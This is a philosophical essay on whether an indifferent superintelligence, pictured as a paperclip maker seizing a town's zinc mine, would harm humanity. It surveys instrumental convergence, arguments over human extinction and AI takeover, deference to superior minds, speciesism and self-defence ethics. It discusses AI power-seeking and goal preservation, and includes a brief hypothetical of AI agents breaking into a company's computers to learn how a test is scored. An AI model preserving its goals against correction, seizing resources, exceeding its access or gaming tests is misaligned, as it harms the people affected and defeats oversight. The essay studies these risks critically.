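When the mine is worth 3, the town can deter an indifferent agent by ensuring that it would lose more than 3 by seizing the mine. A hostile agent counts the town's suffering as a further gain of 3, so the town has to raise that loss above 6. Guards and fences that deter an indifferent agent may therefore not deter a hostile one. The hostile agent will also accept greater losses to attack people who have more to lose.

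This protection doesn't last if the agent becomes more capable. If better machines reduce the agent's loss from seizing the first mine from 5 to 1, the indifferent agent's total rises from −2 to +2 and it takes the mine. The slightly caring agent would still refrain, because its total would be −1.

The formula compares seizing the mine only with doing nothing. If the agent could buy metal worth 7 for a price of 1, it would gain 6 and have no reason to seize the mine for a total of +2. But Bostrom warns against relying on such good behaviour. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for years because cooperation produces more digits. If its situation changes so that destroying people would produce more, its behaviour will change at once, even though its goal has not.

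### Whether agents with unknown goals would seek power

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that most of Bostrom's list doesn't hold up. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too long and he might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the power grid first, because that would delay the milk.

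Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and asks what she would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats those desires as a random draw, in which every possible world gets a value, no world has an advantage over any other, and the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. Given any two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. But when she has more options, or makes several choices in a row, he finds that she leans toward certain kinds of choice:

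- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, so it tends to be middling, while an act with a predictable result is more likely to be the best option or the worst.
- She is more likely to choose acts that allow her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. If nothing else distinguishes the prizes, the chance that she likes today's best is only one in five.
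- In many cases, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that with her present desires she could later choose whichever she prefers of *a* and *b*, but that new desires would make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her two outcomes to pick from and changing them gives her one. If all three outcomes have the same distribution of values, she will prefer to keep her desires two times out of three.

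Gallow finds no similar tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. An agent can want more choices without wanting to live. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is much more likely to start with Russian roulette, because many more of the possible plans begin that way. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

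Gallow's results are convincing for random desires, but real goals may be different. Knowing how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips doesn't help us predict how much she values a world with a million and one. The paperclip maker's goal has a simple pattern, as do most goals that a company would train an AI to pursue, such as earning more money or solving more problems. When a goal is to have more of something, extra resources usually help. Gallow grants the assumption of random desires only for the sake of argument, and concludes that we need to investigate what desires AI systems will have. This seems right, because the orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals training will produce, and instrumental convergence is much more plausible for some goals than for others.

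Other philosophers object to particular steps. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but once it has given up a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at. Even if they are right, the towns may not be any safer, because a machine that ranks futures by their number of paperclips will tend to avoid a change of goal that leads to fewer. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One candidate is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. This works for winning a chess game but is harder to apply to a goal that comes in degrees, like having as many paperclips as possible.

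An agent's final goals may remain unclear even after it has done harm. Suppose some AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into an outside company's computers to find out how the test is scored. They harm the company without having anything against it, much as Omohundro's chess robot would rob a bank. The agents may want a high score for its own sake, or want to do well at the task people gave them. They may also have no stable final goal, only habits that earned rewards in training. The break-in also doesn't prove that they are completely indifferent to the company, since an agent that gave the company's interests a little weight might do the same.

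### Agents that don't need people

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, argues that a very powerful AI would have less reason to attack people, because we would no longer threaten it. It could easily kill us, but there would be almost no point. He compares the fear of such an attack to the idea that Jeff Bezos needs to steal from a minimum-wage worker who might threaten his power. AIs that outperform people at everything could become far richer than us by selling their work honestly, without the risks of trying to take over the world. Barnett still puts the chance that AI with goals unlike ours directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming that AI transforms society this century.

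This is a good reply to the claim that AIs would attack people in self-defence, but it doesn't address the AIs' need for resources. If the towns are built over the zinc, their weakness makes the zinc easier to take and no less useful. An agent that needs human miners also has to make sure they can eat, but it loses that reason to keep them alive once it has better drills. Barnett's critics argue that AIs might eventually gain more from mining cities for raw materials than from employing the people who live there.

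His argument also works better for some stages of AI development than for others. While AIs are still fairly weak, people can shut them down, so we threaten them more, but attacking us would take a lot of resources and might fail. Once they are overwhelmingly strong, they could attack us easily but would gain little safety by doing so. The danger from self-defence may be greatest somewhere in between, when people can still do serious damage and an AI thinks it could win.

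The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez reaches a similar conclusion from the history of relations between species and between human groups. He argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals very often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. People keep bees to pollinate crops, mostly swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and hardly ever think about plankton. He sees no reason to expect AI to be different. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them.

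This comparison is weak because people don't want most of the places where jellyfish and plankton live. Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has been very bad for many rainforest species. Animals whose habitat people want to farm seem a closer match for the towns than plankton do. And even if a more capable agent could avoid the towns as easily as destroy them, it would gain less by avoiding them, because it would have to do without their zinc.

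Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an agent might want power without wanting it enough to drive people extinct. States seek power but don't usually try to destroy all their competitors, perhaps partly because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners. This suggestion depends on the agent caring about people a little, so it doesn't apply to a completely indifferent agent.

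### How much it would cost to spare humanity

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence probably would not leave Earth alone just because space contains far more resources, since an agent that can mine asteroids can mine Earth as well. Anyone who claims it would spare Earth has to show that Earth's resources are not worth the effort of taking. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives on the order of 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> joules more, on average. In a line that Gallow quotes, Yudkowsky says that an AI with no feelings about people either way could still find another use for their atoms.

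The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He accepts that an AI could develop slightly faster by harvesting energy from living things, but he thinks the benefit would be tiny. He guesses that sparing people would delay the AI by something like a month, which would hardly reduce the resources it could eventually reach. He also estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on protecting itself from humanity and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. He argues that when so little is at stake for the AI, people's fate depends mainly on whether it cares about them even slightly.

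The formula from the mine example shows why. Suppose taking over Earth would give the agent a gain of only 0.001 after costs, while the harm to people is still 10. Any *w* above 0.0001 would then make it refrain. But Christiano says that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would decide the matter, so a slight preference for harm could also be decisive. If taking over Earth would instead leave the agent 0.001 worse off, an indifferent agent would leave people alone, but one with a *w* of −0.0002 would attack.

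In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence wouldn't let us keep our sunlight just because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. $77 is about the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford it. This shows that a small sacrifice isn't enough to move an agent that doesn't care at all. Christiano can agree, since his argument is about an agent that cares a little. They disagree about whether an AI built by people would be likely to care in a way that helped us. It might pick up some concern for people from human writing, but as the example with the bits shows, an agent can care about a place and still change it in ways that the residents would hate.

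In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what the systems end up wanting, and that a superintelligence would probably have strange preferences that nobody chose. They think keeping people as workers, trading partners or pets is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy those preferences. They also argue that the AI wouldn't leave us alone, because we could build a rival superintelligence and because the AI's factories and computers would use up what we need to live.

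Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that its argument depends on AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable, a claim she thought the book did too little to defend. If progress is more gradual, developers can study weaker systems, find out what they care about and correct some mistakes before any system is strong enough to ignore them. This objection seems important because even a very small change in how much an AI cares about people could matter a great deal, if Christiano is right about how little a powerful AI would give up by sparing them. But gradual progress also has dangers. Christiano thinks killing most people to win a conflict is an especially plausible strategy for a weak AI, because a very powerful one could easily protect itself without doing so.

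## Whether greater power or intellect overrides human claims

The towns seem to have a strong complaint if the paperclip maker takes their zinc. But it is much more powerful than they are and much better at reasoning, and some philosophers have treated such differences as reasons to give way. One might also think that the interests of such a being would outweigh human ones, or that people who side with the towns are only favouring their own kind.

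### Whether power gives a right to rule

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that God has a right to rule people because nobody can resist him. He rejected the more familiar idea that God's right comes from having created us, which would make obedience a kind of gratitude. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
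2. People are about equal in strength, so nobody can enforce this right, and trying to do so leads to war. They therefore agree to give it up and set up a sovereign.
3. A being with irresistible power has no such reason to give up the right.
4. So that being keeps the right and rules by it.

This argument doesn't require the ruler to be good, or even to be God. Hobbes says that if any man had possessed irresistible power, he too could have ruled at his own discretion. Hobbes cites the Book of Job, in which Job asks why he suffers when he is innocent, and God answers by describing his power.

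Even if the agent has a right to take the zinc, the towns may still have a right to stop it. Hobbes uses "right" to mean a liberty, the absence of any obligation to do otherwise, and one party's liberty doesn't impose a duty on anyone else. Two hungry people, for example, may both be at liberty to take the last apple. Hobbes also insists that nobody can give up the right to defend himself against people who are trying to kill him.

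Hobbes does think people are obliged to obey God, but in *De Cive* (1642) he traces this obligation to their weakness, since people with no hope of resisting have to yield. He adds in a note that if there were two all-powerful beings, neither would be obliged to obey the other. The obligation therefore depends on resistance being hopeless, so his argument doesn't apply while the towns can still cut off the agent's electricity. If they can do nothing at all, the argument applies, but there is no effective resistance left for it to rule out.

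The Catholic philosopher Peter Geach made a similar argument in "The Moral Law and the Law of God" (1969). To someone who asks why God's commands should settle what to do, he answered that it is insane to defy an almighty God, rather than that obeying God is our highest moral duty. He accepted that this was a form of power-worship, but said it didn't justify cringing before earthly rulers, who can inflict only what God allows. So his argument doesn't extend to a superintelligence that depends on mines and power stations.

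Geach's reply suggests a prudential reason not to fight an agent one can't beat, but this reason assumes that submission would help. Geach's God gives commands that people can obey, whereas an indifferent agent may have no use for their obedience, for example if it wants the land under their towns.

The theologian Henry Mansel argued in 1858 that human minds cannot grasp an infinite God, whose goodness may differ in kind from ours, so human moral standards give us no basis for criticizing him. John Stuart Mill replied in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865) that if God's "goodness" isn't what we mean by the word, we have no reason to praise him for it. Mill would call no being good unless it was good in the sense he applied to his fellow creatures. If such a being could send him to hell for refusing, he wrote, "to hell I will go."

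Mill's point also applies to the claim that a superintelligence has values too advanced for people to understand. If we have no idea what makes those values good, we have no grounds for calling them better than ours. But Mill was defending a refusal to praise and worship, which doesn't show that the towns should fight. They could hand over the zinc to avoid something worse and still deny that the agent was entitled to it.

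A few technology enthusiasts come close to saying that whatever wins deserves to win. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether this would still hold if the winner put people in prison camps. He also points out that anyone who only wants to back the eventual winner should back entropy, since it will outlast every civilization.

### Whether people should defer to a better mind

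People often defer to those who know better. Patients take their doctors' advice, and a chess player who disagrees with a strong computer program is nearly always wrong. One could argue in the same way that people should accept a superintelligence's verdict on their own importance:

1. A superintelligence judges nearly every question better than people do, including moral questions.
2. People should defer to a much better judge.
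3. The superintelligence judges that humans don't matter.
4. Therefore, people should accept that they don't matter.

An indifferent agent's behaviour doesn't support premise 3, because taking something isn't a judgment about who deserves it. If an art thief who knows more about paintings than anyone else alive steals one, the theft is good evidence that the painting is valuable, but not that its owner had no right to it.

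Asking the agent for its opinion might not help either. An agent that cares only about paperclips will say whatever leads to more paperclips, and it would benefit if the townspeople believed they had no claim to the zinc. They could still consider its arguments, since a liar can give a good argument, but they would have to assess those arguments themselves rather than defer to the agent.

A harder case is an agent that does care about doing right, has thought about ethics more carefully than any human, and sincerely concludes that the world would be better without people. Its conclusion would be some evidence that human extinction would be good. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people could know that they were dealing with such an agent. We trust chess programs because they win games, but moral judgment has no equally obvious test. Checking whether the agent agrees with people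 on easy moral questions is a poor test, because a dishonest agent could pass it.

Some made-up numbers show how much trust deference would require. Suppose people initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their extinction would be good. They are 90% confident that the agent is honest and always right about ethics, in which case it will announce that extinction would be good if and only if that is true. If it isn't honest, there is a 50% chance that it will make the announcement regardless of the truth, because it would like people out of the way. After hearing the announcement, the probability that extinction would be good is

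(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

That is still less than 2%. It would exceed 50% only if people started out more than 99.8% confident in the agent. Someone who already thought that human life did more harm than good would need less persuading. But extinction can't be undone, so even a moderately convincing case would be a reason to wait and check.

These doubts don't apply if we stipulate that the agent is right. In a footnote, Dung says that if human extinction were morally good and a morally adequate superintelligence set out to cause it, "we probably ought not to resist". This follows fairly easily if all that matters morally is which outcome is best, because someone who resisted would be trying to bring about a worse world.

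Other moral views leave more room for resistance. It can be wrong to bring about a good outcome in a certain way, as when a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. If people have a right not to be killed, the agent might be correct about which world is better and still wrong to kill anyone. The agent might be morally permitted to persuade people to have no more children, but not to poison them.

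Even if the agent would be justified in killing people, they might be permitted to defend themselves. Hobbes thought that a man justly condemned to death by the sovereign was still at liberty to resist his executioners. On his view, someone can have good reason to kill you even if you have no duty to let them. So Dung's "probably" seems right if morality is only about outcomes, but too confident otherwise. Dung's claim also has little bearing on the paperclip maker, whose plans for people don't depend on whether their extinction would be good.

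### Whether a greater being would count for more

Even if a superintelligence had no special authority, its interests might matter more than ours. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. A moral theory that aims only to maximize total welfare seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to such a being.

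In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that two kinds of such beings could become real. A *super-beneficiary* is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A *super-patient* has superhuman moral status, so its interests, such as avoiding pain, count for more than equally strong human interests.

They describe several ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries:

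- They could be cheap to run. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as many months of life.
- They could multiply quickly, because software is easy to copy. A small population could soon outnumber humanity.
- They could think thousands of times faster than people, perhaps even millions, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.
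- They could feel more pleasure. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and a designer wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that this is a problem for other moral theories, not only for utilitarianism. Even if nobody may violate human rights to benefit digital minds, the minds could have a stronger claim than humans to public aid or to unowned scarce resources. This might not affect the towns much if they had already bought their zinc, but they might lose out to a million happier applicants if they were applying for a licence to mine it.

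In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already seems to give humans their moral standing, such as rationality or a capacity for joy. It might have some valuable capacity that we can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be hard to count as one individual. If an AI can split into a hundred copies and later merge, it isn't clear whether we should give it the consideration due to one person, a hundred people or something in between.

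But Schwitzgebel also gives a reason to doubt that having more of a valuable capacity raises a being's moral standing. We don't usually think that people with more intense feelings deserve more moral consideration than calm people, or that better reasoners deserve more than worse ones. Perhaps everyone above a certain threshold has equal standing. A superintelligence would then be our moral equal, however far above the threshold it was. He thinks a being with vastly more of some capacity might still differ from us in kind, or might deserve priority in practice because it had so much more at stake.

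If welfare consists of pleasant experiences and the paperclip maker has no experiences, making more paperclips doesn't improve its welfare. It could improve its welfare if welfare consists of getting what one wants, since something without feelings might still have wants. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some philosophers don't think consciousness is necessary for moral status. But some philosophers who define welfare in terms of preferences exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, and a preference for paperclips may be just as unreasonable.

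Even if the paperclip maker's preferences do count, it isn't obviously a super-beneficiary. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. Its wish has already come true, so giving it zinc wouldn't make it better off. The paperclip maker can always use more zinc, but we would need a way to compare the value of one more paperclip to the agent with the value of a livelihood to a miner. Shulman and Bostrom admit that such comparisons are difficult because the usual mathematical measure of preference strength only compares preferences within one mind.

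High moral standing also wouldn't entitle an agent to be indifferent. Standing determines how much others should care about your interests, and doesn't excuse you from caring about theirs. Suppose the agent's welfare counts 1,000 times as much as a miner's, and it could gain 0.01 units of welfare by causing the miner to lose 20. Its gain would count as 10 and the miner's loss as 20, so it should refrain. An indifferent agent would go ahead because it gives the miner's loss no weight. If the miner has rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a larger total, the agent may have to refrain even when its weighted gain is greater than the miner's loss.

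### Whether siding with humans is a prejudice

Most people would probably side with humans even against a being with greater moral claims. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this kind of preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Bernard Williams (2008) defended it in *The Human Prejudice*.

Williams starts by denying that the universe has a point of view, so there is no cosmic perspective from which humans are either important or insignificant. They are more important *to us*, and our special concern for them doesn't have to express anything more than that.

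Williams responds to the objection that concern for humans still needs a reason, because "he's one of us" is just what a racist might say. He replies that racists who had to justify themselves usually made a further claim, such as that their victims were less intelligent, and that these claims were false. Concern for humans doesn't seem to rely on such claims. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. Williams admits that this concern could still be a deeper prejudice.

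Williams mainly argues that the alternatives to favoring humans have no better foundation. Singer thinks our reasons not to kill an individual should depend on whether that individual has features such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those features matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If they matter because the world is better for containing them, we are again relying on the idea of cosmic importance.

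Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes everyone's suffering equally to heart. Williams thinks that anyone who did this even for a moment would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet.

He then imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth. Animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, but the aliens could have views about how to treat us. Williams thinks that if they came to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should simply defend ourselves. His harder case is aliens who are benevolent, fair and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

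Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as members of a threatened culture appeal to cultural loyalty. He thinks we already have this ethical idea but rarely need to state it, because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal. The collaborators would rely on principles they share with the aliens. But the aliens might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams doubts that the collaborators could then object without suspecting themselves of another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

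In a 2009 reply to Williams, Singer said he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide to remove humanity, but if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought we should reject our tribal instincts and accept it. He also objected that Williams's ideal observer notices only suffering, and argued that an observer who also considered happiness would want to destroy the planet only if life were bad on balance.

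Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on this last point. He suggests that an observer who really felt all the world's pain might find it unbearable even if it felt all the pleasure too. This may be true of a human observer, but utilitarians can use the ideal observer to describe impartial judgment without claiming that anyone could stand to be one, so Singer's objection still seems strong.

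The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argued in 2010 that species membership is morally arbitrary. If we discovered that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't think they mattered any less. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species is unimportant. What matters is an everyday idea based on the way we live with each other, and we would go on calling our silicon neighbours human. This is a good reply to the example, but it makes the boundary of "human" less clear, because if silicon neighbours can count, it is harder to say why a friendly superintelligence never could.

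The philosopher Cora Diamond pointed out that we don't eat our dead. Corpses have no rationality or feelings, so this custom suggests that we care about being human as such. Jeff McMahan, who thinks that how we treat an individual should depend on that individual's own characteristics, grants that such customs are hard to justify on his view. But he asks whether this counts against his view or against the customs. Grau suspects that people's answers reflect a difference in temperament that argument may never remove.

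Savulescu also argues that people could resist the aliens out of self-interest, even if they morally ought to give in. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether resistance could be *morally* justified without loyalty to humans. This objection seems right, but the resisters may still have a prudential reason to resist.

Williams makes a good case that loyalty to humans is a coherent moral idea, but his case that his critics must believe in cosmic importance is weaker. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of college teaching notes, points out that someone who thinks humans are *not* more important can also be judging from a human point of view. Concern for our species and concern for suffering in general are both human values, and they can conflict. The notes also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable.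 Williams is aware that appeals to loyalty often come with lies and violence, but he doesn't give a general test for telling good loyalties from bad ones. Grau doesn't try to say how much being human should count.

The towns can object to the paperclip maker without settling any of this. Williams's aliens are benevolent, and the collaborators believe that giving in would make the world better, whereas the paperclip maker offers only more paperclips. An impartial observer with no loyalty to humans would still have good reason to side with the towns, because the people in them have lives that can go badly. Loyalty to humans matters only when impartial morality seems to favour the other side.

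### Distrusting intelligence without wanting total control

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith explains why he doesn't expect a mind to be good just because it is intelligent. "Deep atheism" is his name for a basic distrust of both nature and bare intelligence, which he finds in Yudkowsky and partly shares. If a good God had made the world, we could presume that whatever exists is good in some way, but Carlsmith sees no reason to presume this without such a God. He compares it to shaking a box of sand. If only a sandcastle would count as good, we shouldn't expect to find one when we open the box. He admits that this depends on what we value, because almost any arrangement of sand will do if all we want is an absence of suffering.

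On this view, intelligence doesn't make an indifferent agent good, because we can use it to reject one value only on the basis of another that we already have. Carlsmith, who is sceptical of moral realism, says that moral realists who expect reason to reveal moral truths should also expect aliens and AIs to agree with us about morality once everyone is clever enough, just as we expect them to agree about mathematics.

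Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, adds that this kind of distrust often comes from personal tragedy or from seeing nature's brutality, and may be more instinct than belief. That could explain why people disagree about it so stubbornly, but it doesn't settle who is right.

The economist Robin Hanson has a less flattering explanation. He thinks people fear AIs because they see them as an alien tribe, and says that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't overly strong words for this attitude. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs his argument as follows:

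1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill or rob people, or to create a future without value.
2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do these things.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Hanson gives two reasons for the second step. He expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them for jobs humans do now, and the law will give them the same incentives to behave. He also expects our descendants to have values very different from ours even if nobody builds advanced AI, because human values have always changed, and mostly not through careful reflection.

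Carlsmith thinks the first of these claims needs more support. An AI can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the power. He also points out that some differences are good reasons for fear. If your neighbour Bob likes murdering people and you don't, it isn't intolerant to worry about Bob gaining power. This seems a fair defence of the towns, who fear the paperclip maker because it gives their welfare no weight. They would have the same reason to fear a human mining company that gave their welfare no weight. Hanson's charge is stronger against someone who assumes an AI must be indifferent because it is an AI.

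The claim about our descendants raises a harder problem. If their values would horrify us even after full reflection, Carlsmith says, it seems to follow that we should try to control them too. He finds this uncomfortable, and explores it further in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values could create a worthless future. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to other people. Two utilitarians who differ slightly about what perfect happiness is might each regard a universe redesigned by the other as a waste. Someone who took this seriously enough would trust nobody else with great power, and might not even trust their own future self, whose values could change after reading a book or falling in love.

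Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he doesn't endorse it either. He thinks many people would do far better with such power than a paperclip maximizer would, but he worries that fear of an uncontrolled AI can turn into a wish to control everything. His example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who wanted to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe to protect human values from destructive competition, while admitting that central control risks producing another Stalin. Carlsmith points out that if seeking power is what makes the AI bad, the same complaint applies to people who want to rule the universe for good ends. He thinks it is easy to forget the traditions of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances that humans have developed when we picture the future as a contest between agents with different goals.

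But in the last essay of the series, Carlsmith writes that it is sometimes right to fight or even kill something before we fully understand it, and gives cancer cells and invading Nazi soldiers as examples. His warning is about how much power people should want for themselves. The towns can fence the mine, or keep the ability to cut off the agent's electricity, without trying to rule anyone. To ensure that no agent with different values could ever gain power, they would also have to control their neighbours.

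## When force against an agent that is not to blame is justified

Suppose the paperclip maker plans to power a new zinc mine by damming a river, which would flood one of the towns and drown the people in it. The agent won't warn anyone because an evacuation would slow the work. The townspeople could stop it by blowing up the computers it runs on. If a human gang had this plan, hardly anyone except a strict pacifist would object to stopping it by force, and most people would justify the force by citing the terrible wrong the gang was about to do. But an agent that can't respond to moral reasons may be no more to blame for drowning people than a falling rock is for crushing them.

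Nobody needs a justification for smashing a falling rock, because a rock has no rights. Whether the same goes for the paperclip maker depends on what sort of thing it is:

- It might have no moral status, in which case nothing anyone did to it could wrong it.
- It might have moral status but no grasp of moral reasons, like an infant. It could have experiences, and know exactly how many people the lake would drown, without understanding that this counts against building the dam.
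- It might understand moral reasons and be unmoved by them, like the ethics professor who steals from a charity box.

If the agent has no moral status, the towns owe it nothing and have to think only about other people. They might owe its owners compensation, and they should ask whether the explosion would hurt anyone nearby. An agent with moral status is a harder case, because destroying it may be a kind of killing.

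### Threats that do nothing wrong

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a deep well and someone throws a man down it. He will crush you to death but survive, because your body will break his fall. You have a ray gun that could vaporize him before he lands. Philosophers call the falling man an innocent threat, because he will kill you without having chosen anything. An innocent aggressor does choose to attack but isn't responsible for it, perhaps because someone has drugged him. The paperclip maker looks more like an innocent aggressor, since it plans what it does. But unlike the drugged man, who will return to normal when the drug wears off, the paperclip maker is already in its normal state.

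The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common ways to justify harming someone. One is that the person is *liable* to the harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances. A murderer whose victim shoots him in self-defence can't complain or claim compensation, and he may not shoot back. The other is that the harm is the *lesser evil*. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one may be doing the right thing, even though the one still has his rights. This justification works only if the good achieved is much greater than the harm. Vaporizing the falling man kills one person to save another, so it isn't the lesser evil. If it is permissible, he must be liable or there must be some other justification.

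Judith Thomson, who devised the example of the light switch, thinks you may kill him. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, starts with a man who hates you and is chasing you round a meadow in a truck. You happen to have an antitank gun, and if nothing else will stop him, you may use it. Now suppose the driver is a stranger whom a villain has injected with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. Thomson thinks you may still fire. Finally, a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff above the deck where you are sunbathing, and you can save yourself only by shifting your awning so that he bounces off and dies on the road below. She thinks you may do that too, and gives the same explanation for all three cases:

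1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right, even if he isn't at fault.
3. You can prevent this only by killing him.
4. Therefore, he has no right that you not kill him.

Her second step is the controversial one. She defends it by pointing out that even the drugged driver has no right to kill you. He therefore has a duty not to, and he will break that duty if he runs you over. This also explains why a passer-by may fire the gun on your behalf and the driver may not fire back.

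Critics object that a falling stone has no right to kill you either, so Thomson seems to imply that stones can violate rights. One reply is that only moral agents have duties, and that a moral agent can fail in a duty without doing anything, as when I forget a lunch I promised to attend. This reply defends Thomson's argument about the man on the cliff, but if the paperclip maker can't grasp moral reasons, it may not be a moral agent, and then it can't violate the towns' rights. If only moral agents have rights, the paperclip maker has none either, and it would still be permissible for the towns to blow it up. But infants seem to have rights without having duties. If the paperclip maker is like an infant in this respect, Thomson's argument doesn't show that it has lost any right.

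Peter Vallentyne tries to fill this gap in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*. He says that when an infant's behaviour harms someone, it is neither just nor unjust, because the infant didn't make a real choice. But he thinks people can still have a right to use force against such intrusions. This seems the better way to justify the towns' self-defence against an agent that doesn't understand morality, because it doesn't require showing that the agent is doing something wrong. An agent that understands morality and ignores it poses no special problem for Thomson, because it has a duty not to drown people and is about to break it.

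### Whether an innocent threat is like a bystander

Michael Otsuka reaches the opposite conclusion about the well in *Killing the innocent in self-defense* (1994). Almost everyone agrees that you may not save yourself by steering a runaway trolley onto a stranger. Otsuka argues that the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than that stranger would be, so you may not kill him either. He extends the argument to innocent aggressors, such as someone whose drink an enemy has spiked. A review on the blog Crooked Timber, *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), calls this result surprising and counterintuitive, which is fair, since it means you may not kill the falling man even if he will otherwise crush you.

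Jeff McMahan argued for much the same view in 1994, and his *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) defends it with a better example. A murderer is about to shoot you, and an innocent woman is standing between you and him. Your gun is too weak to shoot through her, so you could save yourself only by killing her first and then him. Most people think you may not kill her. McMahan asks how this differs from shooting a twelve-year-old soldier whose captors have indoctrinated and drugged him. Neither the woman nor the boy is responsible for your danger, and you would be killing either one to get them out of the way. He suspects that people who would shoot the boy are confusing what is permissible with what is excusable, or relying on habits of thought that suit guilty attackers.

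Helen Frowe had already argued, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), that attackers like the boy differ from people like the woman, because the boy will kill you and the woman won't. She thinks people have to make greater sacrifices to avoid killing someone than to avoid merely being in the way. McMahan answers that nobody can have a duty they are unable to fulfil, and the man in the well can't stop falling. His answer seems right about the man in the well but less convincing about the paperclip maker, which could stop building the dam if stopping served its goal.

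On McMahan's view, people are liable to defensive force only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, though they needn't be blameworthy. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but she chose to do something she knew was risky, so McMahan thinks it is fairer that she die than that the pedestrian does. Critics such as Seth Lazar reply that the pedestrian also knew that walking beside a road was risky, and that such a slight difference in responsibility can't settle who lives.

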